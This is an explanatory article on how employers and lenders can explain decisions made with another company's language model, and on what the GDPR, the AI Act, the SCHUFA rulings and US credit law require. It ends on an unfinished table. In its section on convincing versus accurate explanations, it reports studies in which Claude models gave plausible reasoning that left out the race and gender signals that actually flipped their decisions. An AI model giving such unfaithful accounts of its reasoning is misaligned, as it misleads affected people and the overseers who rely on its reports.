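# Explaining decisions made with large generative models that the deployer does not control

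## Explaining decisions made with someone else's model

Employers, banks and public agencies use large generative models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that have learned from a vast amount of text to write replies to the text they receive. Often the organisation making the decision does not own the model, but sends text to another company's computers and gets text back. Several laws still require the organisation to explain the decision to the person affected, even though it cannot look inside the model or stop the other company from changing it.

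A hypothetical employer has 400 applications for one analyst's job and has bought a screening product from a software company. The product sends each CV, with the job description and some instructions, to a model that a third company runs. The model returns a score out of 100 and a few sentences of reasons. The employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more. One applicant scores 58, gets a rejection, and writes to ask why.

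The case is invented but ordinary. Piernot (2026) also starts from a hiring filter in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, and argues that EU law is becoming clearer about who must explain such a decision, but that the organisation with that duty often lacks the evidence to fulfil it.

### Who can see what

Four parties have a hand in the rejection or feel its effects. The base-model provider trains the large model and offers it to others. The application builder makes a product on top of it. The deployer, here the employer, uses the product and takes the decision. The affected person is the applicant. (The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls the first two the "provider of a general-purpose AI model" and the "downstream provider".)

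| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base-model provider | The model's parameters and internal states, how it was trained, which version ran when | The employer's cut-off of 70, what the recruiter did with the score |
| Application builder | Its own instructions to the model, its settings, anything it does to the score afterwards | The inside of the model |
| Deployer | The applications, the scores and reasons, its own cut-off, the recruiter's part | The inside of the model, and often the builder's instructions and the model version |
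| Affected person | The CV and the rejection | Nearly everything else |

The applicant does not use the system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people in this position indirect stakeholders and gives the example of a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model.

The application builder has interface access, which means it can send inputs to the model and receive outputs but cannot see the model's parameters or internal states. The employer has at most the same access, through the product. The model in the recruitment case is closed, meaning that outsiders can reach it only in this way. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

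### From a CV to a 58

The product first joins the instructions, the job description and the CV into one long text, the prompt. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called self-attention rewrites every token's list as a weighted mix drawn from the tokens in the text. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

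Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three copies of the text's numbers, each transformed using learned parameters. QKᵀ measures how strongly each token matches each other token, and dividing by √d (d is the length of the lists in Q) keeps those values in a workable range. The softmax turns them into weights that add up to one, and these weights determine how much each list in V contributes to the output.

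The weights therefore depend on the text. A regression gives "years of experience" the same coefficient for every applicant, whereas in a language model the words "two years at a logistics firm" can count for more or less depending on everything else on the page.

After its last layer, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the process again. The 58 and the sentences of reasons next to it are both text produced this way, and no step adds up marks for education and experience.

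The model's parameters do not contain a readable rule. Training adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well, and nobody writes down what any one of them is for. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that models learn as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

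A points system lets people work out for themselves how one change would affect a decision, which a chatbot's explanation does not. If an employer gave five points for each year of experience and twenty for a degree, anyone could work out what one more year would be worth. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) compares a simple score like this with a chatbot in an imagined clinic that decides which patients to fast-track. When a member of staff asks what would happen if one blood test came back normal and nothing else changed, the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture, which may be true but which nobody could check.

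Decisions based on free text are harder to explain because free text has no fixed list of inputs. A credit-scoring regression has columns for income and debts, but anything in a CV might affect the decision, including dates, job titles, tone, layout and the name at the top. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university places, and edited the applications to add or remove one attribute at a time. The attributes that shifted decisions included Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formality of writing, which no designer had chosen as inputs and which the models' written reasoning mostly failed to cite.

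Even when a researcher knows that something in the text matters, it can be hard to say which part. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills but different signals of gender and ethnicity. Five models, each in two recruiter roles, estimated a salary for every version. The estimates for male versions averaged roughly 1% to 3% higher in all ten combinations of model and role. Some of that gap came from the name, title and pronouns, and the rest came from descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" rather than "people manager". Anyone trying to explain which feature of the CV caused the lower estimate would therefore first have to decide what counts as a feature.

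### Two obstacles

Two separate problems keep the employer from explaining the decision. Nobody fully understands how these models arrive at their outputs, and the employer cannot see even the parts that somebody could usefully inspect.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs to screen that differed only in signals of race or gender. In four open-weight models, they found the internal patterns that track race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced differences in interview rates from as much as 11% to below 2.5%. They did this without fully understanding the models. They also tested closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but without access to their internals. An employer using a closed model has the same limitation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that explanation methods that read a model's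 internals cannot be used on a model that offers only an interface.

Some of the information the employer lacks is much simpler than the model's internal numbers. Piernot writes that companies that build an AI service into their own software often log inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppose the application builder's instructions include the line "penalise unexplained gaps in employment". The employer may never have seen that line, though anyone could understand it and it might explain the 58 better than any study of the parameters.

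If the employer switched to an open-weight model and ran it on its own machines, it could inspect everything but would still understand only part of what it saw.

### Four answers to "why?"

The applicant's question has at least four different answers, and people call all of them explanations.

The employer could explain in general terms that a language model compares each CV with the job description and scores the fit, and that the employer interviews candidates who score 70 or more. In *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) call this an explanation of "system functionality". They note that it is the only kind anyone can give before a decision, since the reasons for a decision do not exist until the decision is made.

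Or the employer could try to explain what in this CV, with these instructions, led to 58 and not 75. In Wachter and colleagues' credit-scoring example, an explanation of a specific decision covers the data considered in that person's case and the weight each item carried. A lender with a simple scoring formula can look up those weights, but the employer has no such weights to consult.

The applicant may care less about what caused the decision than about what would have changed it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed what are now known as counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give an example from recruitment, in which one additional internship would have got the applicant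 to the interview stage. Researchers call it recourse when the applicant can actually make the change and doing so would obtain a different decision.

An explanation can give a true reason for a decision without telling the person how to get a different one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which disqualifies it. A language model is asked to explain the refusal and correctly cites the assets. The family brings its assets under the limit, applies again and is refused because of the house. Arunkumar tested 20 models on fixed rule systems of this kind, for which one can compute exactly which changes would work. In a sample of refusals, most of which rested on several independent grounds, 37% of the explanations that gave one complete and correct reason would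 still have left a person who acted on them refused. For the applicant's 58, there are no written rules from which to compute which changes would work.

Finally, the applicant may want to know whether the decision was justified. Even if the employer proved that the model marked the CV down for a two-year gap, examining the model could not determine whether two years spent caring for a parent is a good reason to refuse somebody an interview. Górski (2026) makes this argument about credit in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*. A method might correctly attribute 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age without showing that the lender was justified in using it. Górski concludes that a right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

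Writers draw these distinctions differently. Huang and Grote use "justification" only for defending the use of a model at all, across everyone it judges, and "contestability" for giving one person enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. They doubt that counterfactuals support contestability well when the fault lies in the data. If the screening product had dropped the second page of the CV, advice to find another internship would hide the mistake. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, lists six types of explanation, one of which covers who is responsible and whom to ask for a human review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) sets out four functions of its own and warns that supplying one does not automatically satisfy the others, which is true whichever division is used.

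### Convincing and accurate

A simple formula can serve as the explanation for the decisions it produces, but someone has to explain a language model's decision afterwards, using a separate method. This post-hoc explanation can be wrong whether or not the decision is.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, stresses that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. A decision can also be bad even when its explanation is faithful. If a model rejected an applicant for a bad reason, an accurate report of that reason would be useful to the applicant.

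The CV experiment by Karvonen and Marks gives a clear example of plausible but unfaithful explanations. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, a leading model in mid-2025, wrote out its reasoning before each decision, and its interview rate was 10 to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. On 63 CVs, changing only the signal of race or gender flipped the decision. The researchers found no mention of either in the reasoning for those CVs. Any single flip might be chance, since a model can answer the same request differently twice, but the gap in interview rates across the whole set was statistically significant.

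An applicant who received one of those explanations would see neutral-sounding remarks about the CV. A recruiter might check each remark against the CV and find it true. Readers' judgment offers little protection against misleading explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

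Such explanations still have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict what it will do when details of the question change. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. But the study also found a highly misleading explanation from a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5. The employer has only one explanation of one score, and cannot tell from its wording whether it is informative or misleading.

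### What the employer has to find out

The AI Act refers to explaining "the role of the AI system" in a decision. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) interprets this as presumably including why the system produced a particular output for a particular person. That is far harder to provide than a general description, which the phrase could also mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks more generally whether a person has a right to an explanation, "and if so of what?"

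Before answering the letter, the employer needs to know which of the four explanations it is legally required to give, and whether it can give that explanation when it can only send text to the model and read the output.

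## What the law says an affected person must be told

What the rejected applicant must be told depends on where the employer is, what kind of decision it made, and whether a person took a real part in it. In the EU, the applicant can rely on data-protection law and may already be able to rely on the AI Act. People refused a loan have more specific rights, both in the EU and in the United States. Several of these laws require a true account of the factors that affected the decision, but none requires anyone to disclose a model's parameters.

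### Decisions that nobody looked at

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, contains the oldest of the European duties. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision and to state the decision's significance and likely consequences. The controller normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information around the time it obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain.

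The right depends on Article 22, which covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human intervention. Article 22 permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

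If nobody at the employer reads applications that score below 70, the rejection of the applicant who scored 58 falls under Article 22. If a recruiter reads every CV and treats the score as one factor among several, the rejection probably does not fall under Article 22, and the applicant has no claim under Article 15(1)(h). A recruiter who glances at the score and clicks "reject" is closer to the first case, because the EU's data-protection authorities do not count token human involvement.

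Under EU law, a company that produces a score may owe an explanation even when another company acts on it. The leading case, C-634/21, concerns SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, which holds data on about 68 million people according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the banks decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the bureau would owe no explanation, and the bank would owe one but generally not have the information to give it.

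The employer is in almost the same position. By the same reasoning, a software company that produces a hiring score could itself be making the decision, which would raise the question of whether it or the employer owes the applicant an explanation.

There must also have been an actual decision. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. The lower court held it sufficient that such scores could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The higher court set that judgment aside in June 2026 because nobody had established that a decision about this man had followed, or how it had affected him. The job applicant has a rejection letter, so this condition is met.

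These rules may change. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 amended the AI Act but not Article 22 of the GDPR, which a separate EU proposal would simplify. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap*, an academic lawyer's article on credit decisions, describes that proposal as still under consideration. The German scoring law that took effect in November 2026 builds on the current Article 22.

### "Actually applied"

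For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to have a particular decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely ended the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit bureau's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. When she sought an explanation from the bureau, it gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Viennese court enforcing her rights appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought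 she should also receive a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt that list, but held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how. The Court added that the controller must explain even when the operations are complex. It described a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism functions and the result it gave. It said the right's main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

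The word "actually" matters a lot for language models. CK had received a reassuring account that did not match the assessment the operator had used. The Court said the bureau would have to explain the mismatch if the Viennese court confirmed it. A model's written reasons for a 58 meet this standard only if they are faithful.

The ruling also describes a more practical kind of answer, which is to tell CK how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court wrote that the Viennese court could find this sufficient. Such an answer is close to a counterfactual explanation, and *Explaining Credit Scores*, an academic comment on the case, discusses it as one. But the passage concerns profiling of the kind in CK's case and leaves the assessment to the national court, so it does not guarantee that a few what-if statements will always be enough.

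*Explaining Credit Scores* also points out that CK faced two automated decisions. The bureau calculated a score, and the operator then turned her down, arguably because she fell below a fixed minimum. Only the first decision was before the Court. The recruitment case has the same two steps. The model gave a score of 58, and the employer applied a minimum of 70, a step it can explain in a sentence. The comment objects that the ruling neglects professional intermediaries, who could audit an algorithm and help people to sue. They might find a formula very useful even if CK could not use it.

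### Four people against SCHUFA

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these standards on 21 October 2026, in four nearly identical cases. Each claimant had received a letter from SCHUFA in 2023 with a table of scores, rating levels and marks for different types of data. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a German lawyer's account of the lead case, reports that enquiries from the same bank had produced probabilities of payment ranging from 2.13% to 22.43%, and that the letter contained no explanation of the difference.

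The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose how it weighted the most influential criteria and what the score meant. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders in all four cases and sent the cases back, because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had affected anyone. The right to this information arises only if a third party relied decisively on the score in dealing with the person. The "base score", one of the numbers in the letters, may therefore fall outside the right, since SCHUFA says it calculates that score only for the individual's own information.

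The ruling still made it easier for claimants to prove their case, which matters because a rejected customer can hardly prove what went on inside a bank. As Pfitzer explains, claimants now need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable contract decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA proves otherwise. Six regional appeal courts had required more. SCHUFA's side could not rebut the presumption by pointing to the banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because that duty does not establish how much weight the score carries in practice.

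Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule and welcomes it, but thinks the rulings do damage overall. Hubrig objects that people can find out how a system works only after they have lost the loan or the flat, which turns a right to control one's own data into a way to limit harm afterwards. The objection makes no difference to the applicant with the 58, but it matters a great deal to somebody who wants to know how a screening product treats career breaks before applying for forty jobs.

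If a score was decisive, the 2023 letters were inadequate. According to Pfitzer, a list of data types with marks from "++" to "–" is too little. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind the marks and the relative weight of each data type, and it must address obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores. It need not disclose a formula. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that exactly how much detail SCHUFA owes is for Dresden to decide.

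Lower courts have been ruling similarly. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had failed to explain the factors and weighting behind the 85.96% score of a consumer who was then refused a loan.

All these rulings concern statistical scoring, where criteria and weights exist and the dispute is over disclosing them. The employer has no weights to disclose. The rulings could be read generously as requiring it to explain the data it sent, the instructions, the cut-off, and whatever tests show about what changes the score. This reading fits the passage on varying the data. A stricter reading starts from the Court of Justice's remark about complexity and fits the phrase "actually applied". If complexity is no excuse, an employer that cannot state what counted has not complied and would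 have to use a different system. A court could combine the two readings by accepting good tests as an explanation.

### Trade secrets

SCHUFA had long defended its method as a trade secret, and German law used to support it. *I don't know of any other country with such strict data protection*, a University of Oldenburg interview with the law professor Jürgen Taeger, discusses an earlier ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice protected the scoring formula as a trade secret.

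In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that under the GDPR, a controller who believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access where it would compromise a business secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because national law cannot fix the outcome of a case-by-case balance in advance.

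The German judges followed this in October. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports from the written reasons that they rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. Trade secrecy can still justify withholding information in an individual case, but merely asserting it is no longer enough.

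The Austrian rule covered secrets "of the controller or of a third party", so it extended to a software supplier's secrets. Suppose the screening product's instructions do contain the line about penalising unexplained gaps in employment. The employer could not refuse to discuss that line simply because it is the software company's secret. But the procedure depends on the controller having the information and being able to show it to a judge. An employer that has never seen the instructions would first have to get them from its supplier.

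### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR misses. Article 86, in the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output from a high-risk AI system" of a type listed in Annex III. The annex includes recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and Article 86 excludes only its entry on critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so the right to an explanation still applies when a recruiter is involved.

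Article 86 requires the deployer to give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role "in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". Other EU or national law can create exceptions, and the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. A fully automated rejection therefore falls mainly under the GDPR, and Article 86 matters most where a person took part in the decision.

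On a narrow reading, the employer does not have to tell the applicant much. "Role" refers to the procedure, in which the product scored the CVs, the employer interviewed everyone at 70 or above, and a recruiter confirmed the list. The "main elements" of the employer's decision are the score and the cut-off. The employer could easily explain all this in a letter without understanding anything about the model.

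BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, reads the article more broadly in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), as an obligation to disclose meaningful information about the logic and factors behind the decision. BEUC considers this the minimum people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. An applicant who learns only that 58 is less than 70 can do none of those things.

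The narrow reading fits the grammar better, but the broad one gives more weight to the word "meaningful". The broad reading seems stronger when the score decided the outcome, because the main elements of that decision are whatever produced the score. When a recruiter had their own reasons, those may be the main elements, and the model's role may need less explanation. BEUC asks the EU for guidelines on how to interpret the article and how it fits with other laws. It also wants companies to offer explanations without waiting for a request.

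It is also arguable whether the right applies yet. The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The AI Act Service Desk's text, as consolidated at 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to Article 86. On a literal reading of the Act, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

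The argument for the later date is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. If the postponement covers those rules too, no recruitment product is legally high-risk before December 2027, and the right cannot apply to any of them until then. That would fit the delay's purpose of giving companies time. The text supports the literal reading, though, and an employer would be taking a risk if it refused a request today solely because of the later date. A related duty, to tell people that a high-risk system is making or assisting with a decision about them, is in Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027.

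### Credit in the EU

Borrowers have had a further right since 20 November 2026, when the rules under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) began to apply. Article 18(8) covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be solely automated, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000, and it takes effect through national laws.

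The lender owes the explanation, even if another company's model assessed the consumer. As Sargeant quotes the law, the consumer can obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness. The lender must describe the logic behind the automated processing, the risks it carries, and how it affected the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Because the explanation must cover the assessment itself, a general leaflet about how the lender uses AI is unlikely to be enough.

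Germany used the same legislation to add a scoring rule, § 37a, to its Federal Data Protection Act, also with effect from 20 November. The text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the legal affairs committee's recommendation of April. Whoever creates a score must, on request, tell the person:

- which of their data and which criteria went into it
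- how the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria that influence the score most, weigh against each other
- how much the particular score signifies
- what scores exist and who received them

The Federal Court of Justice had found two phrases in the Dresden judgment too vague to enforce: the criteria that influence a score "most strongly", and the score's "significance" (*Aussagekraft*). Both phrases are in the committee's text of § 37a, so judges will have to decide what they mean. The court also held that the GDPR gives no right to an account of a score's significance, so the German rule goes further than European law on that point.

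According to the Bundestag text, the rule covers "probability values" about a person's future behaviour that somebody creates or uses in deciding on a contract with that person, which can be an employment contract as well as a credit agreement. The 58 is probably not a probability value if it only rates how well a CV matches a job description. A supplier that sells its score as the chance that a candidate will perform well or stay two years would find it harder to argue that the rule does not apply. It would then have a more serious problem than having to explain the score, because § 37a forbids using a person's name, age, sex or address to create it, and a CV usually lists most of these at the top.

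People can still receive poor explanations after the rules improve. SCHUFA introduced a new score with twelve published criteria in spring 2026, and vzbv collected complaints about it from March to May. Some people reported asking why their rating had dropped and receiving only general remarks about the method. One wanted to know which specific factors had caused the change and how to improve the score, which are two of the four explanations. The complaints came from advice centres that selected striking cases, so they do not show how common this is.

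### The United States

In the United States, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state its specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a language model made the decision. It covers only credit, so the job applicant cannot use it.

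Regulation B requires a creditor to state the "principal reason(s)" for its decision. The creditor cannot just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. A lender that said only "you scored 58 and needed 70" would therefore violate the regulation, although that answer might satisfy the narrow reading of Article 86.

The American duty is otherwise modest. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe the factors the creditor actually considered, even if their connection with creditworthiness is not obvious. But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply write "length of residence". The commentary also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

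A lender using a language model has to know which four factors belong on the short list. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that a creditor may not use a model so complex that the creditor cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and may not tick the nearest box on a sample form if the real reason is something else. In the 2022 circular, the bureau also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

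The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duties that the circulars interpreted remain in force because they come from the statute and the regulation. A court could reach the same conclusion as the Bureau from the words "specific" and "principal" alone. The withdrawal may still signal lighter enforcement.

Two states are adding broader duties that also cover hiring. Colorado's SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027, replaces the state's 2024 AI law. After an adverse decision about, for example, a job, a loan or a home, the company that used the technology must give the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. This requirement resembles the AI Act's on the "role of the AI system", and could lead to the same argument about how detailed the description must be.

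California's privacy agency issued rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses must comply with the provisions on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Those provisions apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. If an affected person asks, the business must explain the technology's logic and how it processed their information to reach an output about them. Unlike a controller under the GDPR, the business may leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a court or regulator.

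### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the country's version of the GDPR. It replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow automated decisions and keep the strictest limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. When an organisation makes a significant decision with "no meaningful human involvement", it must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Sargeant objects that people may get only general information when they need a personal explanation to use those rights, and that firms have an incentive to add token human involvement. Sargeant would prefer a right to reasons for every adverse credit decision, as in the US, whether a person or a machine made it. The argument is that creditors who know they must give reasons will be less inclined to discriminate.

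### Which explanation, and how far inside the model

The table sorts the main duties by what the affected person can learn from them.

| Duty | Applies from | How the system works | Why this result | What would have changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | May 2018 | Yes | Yes | One possible way to comply |
| AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026 or December 2027, disputed | Its role in the procedure | Disputed | Not required |
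| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | 20 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| German § 37a | 20 November 2026 | Criteria and their weights | The person's data and the score's significance | Not required |
| ECOA and Regulation B | In force | No | Principal reasons | Not required |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Its part in the decision | Depends on the reading | Not required |
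| California's rules | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Not required |

The last column is surprisingly empty, since many people who ask "why?" want to know what to do next time. Even the passage in CK's case concerns only what variation in the data would have altered the result, not whether the person could bring that variation about. An answer such as "if you were ten years younger" could therefore fit the passage while offering no recourse.

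The table has no column for justification because none of these duties requires the decision-maker to show that its reasons were good. Górski makes the same complaint about explanation in general. The German rule on a score's significance comes closest to requiring this. Other laws, especially anti-discrimination law, do test the reasons themselves, and an explanation can give a person the information to use those laws.

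The GDPR duty is the clearest about the inside of the model, because the Court of Justice expressly held that a formula or a step-by-step description would not be enough. A printout of a language model's parameters would fall even further short for the same reason. The directive also refers to the "logic" of processing, so it probably requires the same sort of account as the GDPR. Regulation B does not even require the creditor to explain how a factor worked. Article 86 concerns the system's role, which a deployer can describe from outside the model, at least on the narrow reading.

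The German requirement to state weights is the difficult one to meet with a language model, because no criterion has a weight that somebody can look up. A company could estimate each criterion's average influence by testing many CVs, but that average may not match the criterion's influence on a particular person's application.

Accuracy is the harder demand in most of these laws. "Actually applied" in the GDPR case law and "actually considered" in the commentary on Regulation B both concern what produced the decision, so a lender or employer cannot simply name the factor that sounds most reasonable. It does not have to publish the model's internals, but it needs some evidence that the factors it names affected the decision.

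## Who in the supply chain owes which explanation

An employer that needs evidence about a score has to get much of it from other companies. Under the AI Act, the base-model provider documents its model for the application builder, the builder writes instructions for the employer, and the employer answers the applicant. Only the employer's answer has to explain an individual decision. Everything the employer receives describes a model or product in general, and would be the same for all 400 applicants.

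The duties at each stage also begin at different times. The rules for base-model providers have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The builder's duties fall under the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027, so until then base-model providers must equip builders to meet obligations that do not yet apply.

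### What the base-model provider hands over

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a base-model provider to prepare two sets of documentation. The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can request the first set. The second goes to companies that intend to build the model into their own products. A provider that publishes its model's parameters and releases it under a free and open-source licence owes neither set, unless the model is capable enough to count as a "systemic risk".

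Two annexes give the minimum contents. Annex XI, the authorities' list, covers how the provider trained the model, why it made its main design choices, what the model is "designed to optimise for", where the training data came from and how the provider checked that data for bias. For systemic-risk models, it also covers evaluation results. Annex XII, the builder's list, is closer to a specification sheet and includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the number of parameters, the licence, the longest input the model accepts, and the type and origin of the training data.

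The builder's list is almost a subset of the authorities' list in Annex XI. It omits the reasons for the design and the evaluation results, but includes a few practical details that Annex XI lacks, such as the maximum input length. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) call it a strict subset and argue that builders need the fuller documentation to meet their own obligations.

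Article 53 treats Annex XII as a minimum, so a builder could claim more than the annex lists. The article also requires documentation that gives builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enables them to comply with the Act. If a builder cannot tell employers how to interpret a score without knowing how the model behaves on long CVs, it would have a fair argument that the base-model provider must supply that information. But the same provision protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the base-model provider also has an argument for refusing.

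Many details of this exchange come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that helps base-model providers show compliance. Signatories record the required information on a standard Model Documentation Form. Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely follows the two annexes, so builders learn little more from it. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

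The Code does help regulators. Under its first commitment, the AI Office can request documentation on behalf of a national authority that is checking a high-risk product built on another company's model. An authority investigating the screening product could therefore read documents about the model that the product's builder has never seen.

### What the builder owes the employer

Under Article 11, the builder of the screening product will have to write technical documentation. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, test reports, and how the builder used models from other companies. An instruction such as "penalise unexplained gaps in employment" is a design choice, so it ought to appear in the documentation. But the documentation is for regulators, and the Act does not require the builder to show it to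 the employer.

The employer gets instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the product's purpose, its accuracy, what could make it less accurate, and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the product's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A builder might respond that its product has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe.

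That response would not satisfy the article's first paragraph, which has no such qualification and requires the builder to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. A product whose scores no recruiter could interpret would break these rules even if its manual were complete.

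Interpreting a score may still require less than explaining it. A recruiter could know that 58 is a below-average match, that the product often misreads two-column CVs, and that a three-point difference means nothing. The recruiter can then use the score sensibly without knowing why it came out at 58. The Act does not specify which kind of understanding it requires. Technical standards might eventually settle this, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards planned for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, and it covers quality management.

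| Document | From and to | Main contents | Help in explaining the 58 |
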